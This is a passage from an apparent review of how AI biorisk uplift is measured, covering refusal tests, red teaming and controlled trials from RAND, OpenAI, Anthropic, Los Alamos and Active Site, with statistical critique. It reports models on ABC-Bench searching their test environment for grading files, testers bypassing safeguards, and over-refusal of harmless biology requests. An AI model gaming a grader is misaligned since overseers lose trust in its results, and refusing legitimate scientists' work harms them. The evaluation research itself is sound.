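| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge, with written answers | 96 | 14% (above the average PhD biologist) | 47.9% |

None of the four tests is strictly saturated, but all thirteen models beat the human reference on the pathogen test, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other. Developers can still use these tests to measure progress between generations of models, but can no longer learn much from them about whether a model knows more than a typical specialist, because it nearly always does.

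Refusals make some comparisons between models unreliable. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the pathogen and molecular biology questions, but did better than other models on the ones they answered. Excluding refusals means that models are scored on different sets of questions, while counting them as wrong treats a model that declined to answer as if it didn't know the answer. Some developers give testers access to helpful-only versions, which avoid both problems.

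SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a move towards tests of AI agents. SecureBio's ABC-Bench includes a DNA design task with ten examples. In Reflection AI's comparison, three of the thirteen models succeeded at every completed attempt, and eleven solved all ten examples at least once in three tries, so the task is already close to saturated. Passing its automatic checks doesn't show that a design would work with real materials, and ten examples are too few to conclude much about other designs.

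### Red teaming by experts

Expert red teaming lets a biologist go beyond a fixed set of questions, which covers only what its writers thought to ask. The biologist can follow up on an interesting answer, change direction, and judge whether the whole conversation would help an attacker. Anthropic's 2023 work with Gryphon Scientific was an early example. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists expert red teaming as one of many methods, along with question sets, computer tasks and trials with human participants.

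OpenAI paired biologists with people experienced in bypassing models' safeguards because each group had skills the other lacked. Working alone, a biologist may give up at the first refusal, while an experienced tester may count a confident but useless answer as a success. Together, they can notice both mistakes.

Red teaming can show that a failure exists and roughly how much skilled work it took to find. Developers also publish percentages, which are harder to interpret. OpenAI told Chow that in a thousand hours of red teaming, its safeguards had flagged and blocked 98.7% of unsafe conversations about biology. That figure covers only the conversations the red teamers produced, and it does not measure how often a real attacker would fail, partly because an attacker can try again. If each conversation had an independent 1.3% chance of getting through, someone who made 50 attempts would have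 a 48% chance of getting at least one through. In practice, the attempts would not be independent. OpenAI may suspend the account after catching the first attempt, which lowers the chance, but a person who finds one weakness may be able to use it repeatedly.

A session in which experts find nothing is even harder to interpret, because the result depends on their skill, time and access. Ho and Berg complain that developers' reports often omit who did the red teaming and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability. Most of that information wouldn't help an attacker, so information hazards don't justify leaving it out.

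### Testing what a model refuses

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a SecureBio test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, separately from how much dangerous biology they know. The test doesn't score answers for correctness. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 requests, each of which needed unanimous approval over three rounds of review. The specialists thought models should refuse 398 of the requests when they come from the general public. Of these, 249 could contribute to a catastrophe and 149 are about dual-use research. The other 144 are harmless, though many are deliberately close to the boundary. Models should answer these, so a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything.

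Marshall and colleagues ran the test on 52 models, ten times each. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the high-risk requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, but it also wrongly refused about 34 of the 144 harmless requests, answering only 76.3% of them. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests. The strictest models mainly made mistakes on requests near the boundary, which a virologist or a biosafety officer might run into every week but a botanist would probably never notice.

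The test also understates how much refusals hinder scientists, because it scores a refusal of any of the 149 dual-use requests as correct, even though Marshall and colleagues want verified researchers to receive answers to those questions. A model that scores well on that part will therefore refuse to help a legitimate virologist who lacks special access with those requests.

A refusal score in a safety report can be out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk requests had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its treatment of harmless ones had barely changed, so a model can refuse dangerous requests more often without also refusing more harmless ones. Google appears to have added a filter outside the model. The refusal rate on high-risk requests fell from 67.2% to 52.3%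 for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68% for Grok 4.20, and stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.8.

The choice of judge may matter nearly as much. BioTIER uses a panel of three AI models to judge whether an answer is a refusal. Marshall and colleagues measured a refusal score of 47.1% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, while Reflection AI measured 61.3% on the same 398 requests. The model's weights are fixed, so its safeguards cannot have changed between the two tests. The two teams used different panels and settings, and Reflection AI's panel included GPT-OSS-120B itself. A 14-percentage-point gap is large enough to undermine comparisons between companies that run the test on their own.

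The results still revealed a specific fault. One theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous requests that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every request about it. Marshall and colleagues left the theme's name out of the published paper, which seems right, since developers can fix the gap without the public knowing what it is.

Marshall and colleagues also found that only 10 of the 398 high-risk requests were reliably refused by every model. One company's strictness therefore offers limited protection while other capable models are available, and they argue for a common minimum standard. This finding supports shared rules more strongly than any single model's score does. But it doesn't show that the permissive models gave accurate or useful answers, because BioTIER counts a wrong answer as a failure to refuse.

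### What a score can settle

Specialists write these questions in specialist language and supply much of what a novice would lack, including which details of the experiment matter and a short list of possible explanations. A beginner with a failed experiment has to notice the relevant details first. On the molecular biology test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, models alone scored 49% while novices consulting them scored 25%, so a model's own score is a poor estimate of how well a novice would do with its help.

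Outsiders can't check private questions for errors or relevance. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* argues more broadly that policymakers should not rely on assessments without a sound theory or rigorous method, and it calls for clear controls and realistic conditions. But privacy keeps the answers out of training data and out of people's reach. In the novice study, some participants came across questions from two public tests online. Sharing the questions among developers partly solves the problem of checking them. According to TakeOverBench, Anthropic says the VCT is available through the Frontier Model Forum, so several competitors can examine the same questions. Review by an independent panel with access to the questions and answers would be more convincing.

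The most common objection is that doing well on a test is different from doing well in a laboratory. Multiple-choice questions cannot measure the physical side of tacit knowledge, such as a steady hand, or whether someone can obtain equipment. Ho and Berg accept this but think sceptics may exaggerate it, because the VCT tests the part of tacit knowledge that people can put into words. Cai reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio has begun checking AI-written procedures in real laboratories. The trial of beginners that surprised the forecasters is a reason to take the objection seriously.

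Even so, a test that cannot prove danger may be able to rule it out. If a model cannot answer basic troubleshooting questions, it is unlikely to coach anyone through a difficult experiment. Some invented numbers show why a low score is worth more than a high one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the test 95% of the time, but a harmless one would also pass 60% of the time, because the test is fairly easy. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

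(0.2 × 0.05) ÷ (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. Ho and Berg also conclude, without doing the calculation, that low scores are reassuring but high ones are ambiguous.

A low score is reassuring only if the test measured the model's full ability. Refusals, poor prompting or badly designed tools can hide what a model is able to do, and a model might also behave differently if it recognised the test. On ABC-Bench, Reflection AI noticed that Beam and several other models speculated about how the grader worked, and some searched their test environment for grading files. The searches found nothing useful, and the behaviour had no consistent relationship with the models' scores. Even so, testers who want to rule out danger now have to read the transcripts as well as the results.

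The larger problem is that the best models no longer score low on these tests. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* anticipated this. It describes a developer whose model does very well at olympiad biology, and critics who reply that the answers were already on Google. It proposes a test so hard that passing it would alarm even sceptics.

Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, so its newer assessments test whether a model can replace or speed up expert researchers, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains. A low score on such a test could again be reassuring. However, it is hard to find people to write one, because the average biologist with a doctorate scores below 14% on World-Class Biology and could not reliably check the answers.

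## Controlled trials on paper and at the computer

Researchers run controlled trials to measure how much a model helps people with a task. They randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then compare the results. Random assignment tends to spread skill and patience evenly, so a large gap between big groups probably comes from the model, but small groups can differ a good deal by chance.

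Participants in these trials answer questions, write code or draft plans, without handling biological material. Graders can score most questions with an answer key, but plans need specialists to mark them against a rubric (a list of what earns points). Ideally, the specialists don't know which participants had access to a model, because a grader who expected AI to help might give its users the benefit of the doubt.

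### Two trials with the models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports the RAND experiment that sceptics cite, which ran in the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four invented scenarios, with three teams to each. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and the other two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

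Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Two of the eight worked at RAND and two were affiliated with Gryphon Scientific, which collaborated on the study. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of score with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

One team with a chatbot scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology. An attack needs both parts to work, so the formula gave the team's plan 2.37, well below the ordinary average of the two scores, 2.88.

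Plans written with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and plans written without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to carry out.

RAND concluded that language models do not raise the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024) thought this might be an overstatement, because the study covered only planning. The study also had few teams. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could detect a difference of about one point on the nine-point scale, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. One of the two chatbots also refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users often went back to searching the web.

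Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with a chatbot, to one scenario. Two that knew little about biology or AI wrote the worst and third-worst of the fifteen plans. The other team was skilled at getting around refusals and wrote the best plan, but judging from its chat logs and interviews, it seems to have done so by reading scientific papers carefully. Only four specialists graded that plan, without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

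Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, gave a US Senate forum an early account of the same experiment that December. He said that teams with a model had planned the operational side significantly better, though he called the finding preliminary. The final report does not support that finding, because those teams averaged 3.38 for operations and the others 3.06, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

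OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which lists Casagrande among its authors, describes a trial that OpenAI and Gryphon ran with 100 people working individually. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Gryphon wrote five research tasks, one for each stage from choosing a threat to releasing it, and based each on a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers. Participants had up to five hours. A Gryphon virologist graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist and an AI model checked the grades.

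GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but it did not save time. Completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively, although OpenAI suspected that this might only be because models write longer answers.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. A researcher who makes 50 comparisons at the usual 5% level should expect two or three false positives even if the model has no effect. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of 50 comparisons would have to be significant at the 0.1% level. Many real effects fail to meet such a strict threshold. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison.

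OpenAI argued that a method designed to prevent false alarms is poorly suited to this field, because a missed danger can do much more harm than a false alarm. The point is fair, but the remedy is to choose the most important comparison before collecting any data. Choosing it afterwards makes it too easy to find an effect.

OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The biologists' larger gain therefore doesn't show that experts benefit more than students.

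### Anthropic's planning trials

By May 2025 Anthropic had assessed Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in a trial that gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not state whether it assigned people at random or whether Deloitte knew who had used Claude.

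The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, which are ratios of average scores, not of success rates. Every participant made at least one critical error, so apparently nobody in any group produced a plan that would work.

Anthropic's threat analysis treated an uplift of 2.8 or less as acceptable and an uplift of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. An uplift of 5 was impossible because the control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative threshold for significant risk was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 75.

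Opus 4 scored below 2.8, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out a dangerous level of help and switched on stronger safeguards. The uncertainty in the figures supports that decision. Anthropic reported the averages for the control and Opus 4 groups with a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points, but didn't explain what the range meant. Suppose it was the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differed, among nine people in each group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the uplift, meaning a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of such studies, would then run from 1.8 to 3.6. If the 13 points were already a 95% margin of error, the interval would run from 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not establish whether Opus 4's true uplift was above or below that threshold.

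Anthropic has continued to run such trials. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the safety report for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), average scores in a virology trial ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. Participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The error count is probably more informative than the score, because one fatal mistake can ruin a plan that otherwise scores well. By that measure, the newer model helped more, but its users' plans were still far from sound.

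### Novices with several models

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio and university researchers on a broader trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026. The researchers gave novices eight sets of tasks and let some of the novices use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

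The eight sets were the VCT, SecureBio's pathogen, molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests, LAB-Bench, ABC-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of very difficult academic questions) and a long virology design exercise. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each task from the VCT, the pathogen and molecular biology tests and LAB-Bench. The limit was four hours for Humanity's Last Exam, five for ABC-Bench, six for World-Class Biology and thirteen for the virology exercise.

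Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the arts and social sciences, answered the written questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results in both conditions, but the conditions were not randomly assigned. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, did ABC-Bench and the virology exercise. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

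Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Some of the scores were:

| Task | Time allowed | Internet only | Internet and models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A DNA design task from ABC-Bench | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology exercise | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

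The virology exercise was the exception. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, which may have removed the part of the work where a model would have helped most. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is weak evidence either way.

Across all eight sets, the paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates used elsewhere for uplift. Odds compare the chance of being right with the chance of being wrong:

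odds = accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them. Accuracies of 5% and 17% correspond to odds of 0.053 and 0.205, so the odds ratio is about 3.9, close to the published figure given the rounding. But the uplift, 17% ÷ 5%, is only 3.4, and the difference is 12 percentage points.

The same conversion works for the confidence interval. If accuracy without models was exactly 5%, an odds ratio of 2.63 corresponds to 12% accuracy with models, and 6.87 corresponds to 27%. Models could therefore plausibly have multiplied accuracy by anywhere from 2.4 to 5.3. Even the low end is a clear benefit, though it means models might help novices answer one more question in fourteen correctly. At the high end, they might answer about one more in five correctly and would still get nearly three-quarters wrong. The interval covers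 only statistical error and doesn't show whether ten people, most of them staff on hourly pay, resemble anyone who would attempt an attack.

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. They scored 27.7% on the VCT against the experts' 22.2%, and 41.3% on the pathogen test against 31%, but scored lower on molecular biology, with 25.3% against 32.5%. The novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, and the experts had 15 to 30. More time seems to have helped novices without models very little, since their scores hardly changed as they worked, while scores with models rose on most sets. Still, the experts might have narrowed the gap with another hour.

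Novices also had trouble judging which answers to trust. When people with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without them. Such overconfidence matters more in a long project than in a test, because someone who builds on a wrong answer may not discover the mistake until much later. About 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

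### Why the results changed

The reported effect grew from nothing measurable in the first of these trials to a large gain in the last. Better models explain part of the change. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's own trials, where uplift under Deloitte's updated rubric rose from 1.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the contrast with RAND's result to progress in models since 2023. But RAND's teams also faced refusals, while Anthropic's participants used Claude without safeguards, so progress in models cannot explain the whole difference.

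Opinions changed at RAND as well. In the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) used examples to argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples, like red-teaming findings, do not measure uplift.

Longer tasks probably helped too, since a model has more chances to correct a mistake in five hours than in the 20 to 30 minutes that OpenAI's participants spent on each task. Task length cannot be the whole explanation, because RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per person and showed no measurable gain.

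With several models, users can check one model's answer against another's. In the 2026 trial, 83% of participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing them. No group had only one model, so the trial could not measure the effect of having several.

Scoring also changed the apparent size of the effect. RAND and OpenAI reported differences in points on a scale, while the later trials reported ratios. Because the VCT gives no partial credit, novices with only the internet scored close to zero, so even a small gain in points produces a large ratio. RAND's teams were meant to include someone with experience of biology, which left a model less to add. Since the trials differ in so many ways, nobody can say what share of the increase came from better models. Repeating an old trial with new models but the same tasks, participants and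 graders would give a much better estimate.

### Objections to paper trials

The most serious objection is that these trials grade plans without testing whether anyone could carry them out. RAND's graders did not consider the laboratory work at all, and Anthropic describes text-based trials as "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations. Partial credit adds to the problem because the steps depend on one another, so a plan can earn 63% of the marks and have no chance of working. OpenAI's rubric partly dealt with this by giving no credit for later steps in a section when someone had missed an early one.

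Defenders of these trials can reply that planning is a necessary stage, so a model that clearly helps with it removes one obstacle, and that a poor result is reassuring, as it is on written tests. Ho and Berg think the existing tests are not strong evidence that amateurs could build a weapon with a model's help, but make the danger plausible enough to justify most of Anthropic's precautions. That seems right for a decision about safeguards, which a company can relax later, but the same evidence would be a weak basis for claiming that an attack has become likely.

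Graders also disagree, though RAND's eight specialists mostly agreed from the start. Their scores changed modestly after discussion, but the average drop of more than half a point was over twice the 0.22-point gap between teams with and without a chatbot. Anthropic considered one of its other tests, a set of weapons questions marked by people, to have low reliability because graders disagreed. More graders and more detailed rubrics reduce the problem.

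Blinding may not fully hide which plans were written with a model. In the 2026 trial, people with models wrote answers that were 38 words longer on average and contained many more step-by-step lists. An experienced grader could learn to recognise that style and might reward it. Having an editor rewrite every plan in the same format before grading would help, although the editor could accidentally fix or introduce errors.

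Another complaint is that the developer sets the pass mark for its own product. Anthropic set a danger mark that no score could reach, which suggests that an outsider should have checked the numbers before the trial. Anthropic used its discretion cautiously, adding safeguards even though Opus 4 scored under the acceptable limit. A company in more of a hurry could use the same discretion to dismiss a result slightly above the limit. Amazon's planning study left less room for such discretion because it fixed its definition of material uplift before collecting data.

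A developer can also avoid the question by not running a trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six developers it compares (Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI). OpenAI's GPT-4 study evidently did not count, perhaps because it was more than a year old. It would be unreasonable to criticise Anthropic's pass mark more harshly than other developers' lack of trials.

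The trials are small partly because they are expensive and partly because each participant learns something about a dangerous subject. OpenAI limited its numbers for the second reason, and it required background checks and confidentiality agreements. A small trial can detect a very large effect, so a clear positive result deserves attention. If it finds nothing, that mostly just rules out very large effects. RAND's result was therefore weak evidence that the chatbots of 2023 were harmless, and it is even weaker evidence about current models.

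## Controlled trials in working laboratories

To test whether beginners can carry out laboratory work and not just plan it, researchers have to bring them into a wet lab, give some of them an AI model and see who finishes. These trials are slow and expensive, and only two groups seem to have published detailed results. Los Alamos National Laboratory tested ten people, and the nonprofit Active Site tested 153.

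### The Los Alamos pilot

OpenAI (2024) described its planned study with Los Alamos as the first laboratory experiment with a model that could see and hear as well as read. The model was GPT-4o, whose real-time voice system OpenAI had not yet released. A beginner could point a camera at unfamiliar equipment and ask what to do, instead of describing it in writing. OpenAI planned to test both experts and novices on standard, harmless tasks that could stand in for more worrying ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) published its own announcement the same day and mentioned only experts as participants, although its stated concern was that AI could help non-experts.

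*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) appeared 17 months later and describes a smaller pilot. All ten participants were Los Alamos employees with no wet-lab experience. The team randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, which they prompted by typing.

Each participant had about three days to make a harmless laboratory bacterium produce proinsulin, from which the body makes insulin. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and anyone who failed could try once more. The team used a mass spectrometer, an instrument that identifies molecules by their mass, to look for proinsulin in the finished samples.

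| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Proinsulin confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The preprint gives inconsistent figures for how many people in the internet group finished within two attempts. Its text reports one person finishing on the first attempt and one more on the second, but gives the total as three. The preprint's day-by-day results for each participant show two people finishing on the second attempt, so three is correct, and the o1 group's final lead was one person, not two.

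The uplift is threefold on the first attempt, 1.3-fold after two attempts and 1.5-fold for confirmed proinsulin. The 1.5-fold figure is the best summary because the preprint's methods section defines success as detecting proinsulin, but the groups are so small that all three figures are weak evidence.

Fisher's exact test shows why. Suppose o1 made no difference, so that the same four people would have finished on the first attempt whichever group they were in. The question is then how often random assignment would put at least three of those four in the o1 group. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten. In 50 of them, exactly three of the four are in the o1 group (10 ways to choose three of its five members, times 5 ways to choose one from the other group). In another 5, all four are. So

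P = (50 + 5) ÷ 210 ≈ 0.26

If o1 made no difference, a lead at least this large would therefore occur about one time in four. The test is one-sided, so it counts only results that favour o1. The same calculation gives 0.5 for each of the other two rows. With one success in the internet group, the result would have been significant at the usual 5% level only if all five people using o1 had finished on the first attempt.

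Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, for example by working out another prompt without giving away the next step. People who reached a dead end got brief guidance before their second attempt. This let the team observe later stages that some participants would otherwise never have reached. But it also gave the internet group someone to ask, which is much of what a model is supposed to provide. The help may have narrowed the gap between the groups, and it makes both success rates poor estimates of what beginners can do alone.

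### What the Los Alamos team learned

In early trials the team used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, as OpenAI had planned, and watched volunteers work with it. The volunteers found it distracting and mostly went back to reading text. Its voice or frequent questions annoyed some, and others had trouble positioning the camera. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which the team called the "red-button" problem. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but participants said reading o1's long answers slowed them down.

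So the feature OpenAI expected to speed up learning was a hindrance. This result comes from an early interface, and Romero-Severson and colleagues still expect vision and voice to be essential for a good laboratory assistant. They also suggest that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. This seems unlikely to work well, because it would hinder every student in a teaching laboratory and an attacker could look for the manual.

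The team recommends five criteria for choosing a task, in order of importance. The task should be safe, so that no likely mistake could create a hazard. It should be "resolving", meaning that few people can finish it without AI. It should be representative of something an attacker in a stated threat model would need to do. It should be segmented, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. It should be objective, with results that depend more on measurements than on an observer's impressions. The proinsulin task did badly on the second criterion because most of the internet group eventually finished it. The team suggests making such tasks harder by limiting time or adding faults, such as mislabelled samples, for participants to diagnose.

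Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should not aim for statistical significance. They say that people differ too much and that nobody currently needs a single go or no-go answer from such studies. Their advice to record mistakes in detail is good, because a developer can't design a safeguard without knowing where a model helps. But Los Alamos said in 2024 that the work would follow OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, under which a model either needs the High safeguards or does not. Someone making that decision needs to know how much the model helps as well as how it helps.

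Their suggested rule for the size of a study is also odd. It divides one by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so a 1% chance calls for about 100 people in the AI group. An attacker's persistence matters for the threat model, but it doesn't determine how many participants a trial needs to measure a model's effect.

OpenAI had a modest part in the finished study, according to the preprint's closing notes. Los Alamos paid for the study through an internal research programme and a fellowship. OpenAI provided access to the models, and two of its employees gave technical assistance. All four authors work at Los Alamos and declare no other conflicts of interest. The notes don't mention whether OpenAI reviewed the draft or had a say over publication.

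### The Active Site trial

Active Site ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that the 153 participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied or had studied biology, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. These models ran without safety classifiers.

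The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce by itself. The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, which together model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

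Active Site took more care over bias than any of the paper trials. It registered its main outcome in advance and published its analysis code. Participants used pseudonyms, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI. After the trial, Active Site lowered the pass mark for virus production because it had given participants too little material to reach the original one. The data analysts did not yet know who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either one.

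The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design, considered the ethics of publishing and authorised publication. The funders were consulted but had no authority over the trial's design or operation. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also helped with design and operations.

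The Forum's members benefit from a finding that models barely help beginners. Blinding and advance registration would have made it difficult to produce that finding on purpose. The publication process is a weaker safeguard, because a board that can authorise publication can presumably also refuse it.

These are the success rates, with the less precise ones taken from Active Site's own summary of the trial:

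| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The main outcome, in the last row, was completing all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people without AI did so, compared with four of the 77 with AI (P = 0.759, again one-sided).

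The AI group did better on two of the three core tasks but slightly worse overall. Judging from the percentages, 14 people with AI and nine without it succeeded at virus production, which participants could attempt only once they had grown cells. Only four of the 14 and five of the nine completed all three tasks, so the others had presumably failed at cloning. For cloning, participants with AI needed a model to analyse DNA sequences and recommend the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. These participants submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the correct ones.

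Cell culture showed the clearest benefit. The difference of 13.6 percentage points narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy because excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection of random assignment. Neither result would be significant after the kind of correction for multiple comparisons that OpenAI applied to its GPT-4 trial.

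Active Site also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of them, all except the final step of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17, apparently from a different way of counting.) These are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because participants had to complete each step of a task before reaching the next, and a group that starts well will usually stay ahead for several steps. A statistical model that allows for the order of the steps put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

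### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will find a significant difference when there is a real one of a given size. Active Site wanted 90% power and assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

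Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 8.6 is the constant for 90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. With Active Site's assumptions, n is about 72, close to its target of 75. But the internet group's actual success rate was 6.6%. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, to 13.2%, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, or 700 in all.

The planners had consulted experts and run pilot tests, and they expected 58.5% of the internet group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production. The actual rates were only 18% and 12%. The forecasters who predicted the trial's result were also too optimistic about beginners.

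*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* estimates that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17.5%.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The data are compatible with an AI model cutting the number of successful beginners by three-quarters or multiplying it by two and a half. "No significant difference" here means that the trial was too imprecise to rule out either possibility.

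The trial did rule out a very large effect. The difference between the groups was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), so the 21.6-point gain that the planners had assumed is very unlikely. The ten-point gain in the coaching test proposed by Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, is also slightly outside the interval, but his test was for science graduates working for three months. By that standard, mid-2025 models were probably not yet good coaches for undergraduates working for two months.

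Active Site combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32. These results call for caution because Active Site chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, but a modest benefit is still the most plausible reading of the whole trial.

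The trial also illustrates why threat models should not treat stages as independent. Multiplying the internet group's rates for the three core tasks gives 0.553 × 0.184 × 0.118, or about 1.2%. The actual rate of completing all three was more than five times higher, because people who succeeded at one task were much more likely to succeed at the others. The few talented beginners who completed all three matter more for assessing the risk of an attack than the average participant does.

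### The British studies, and the missing trials of 2026

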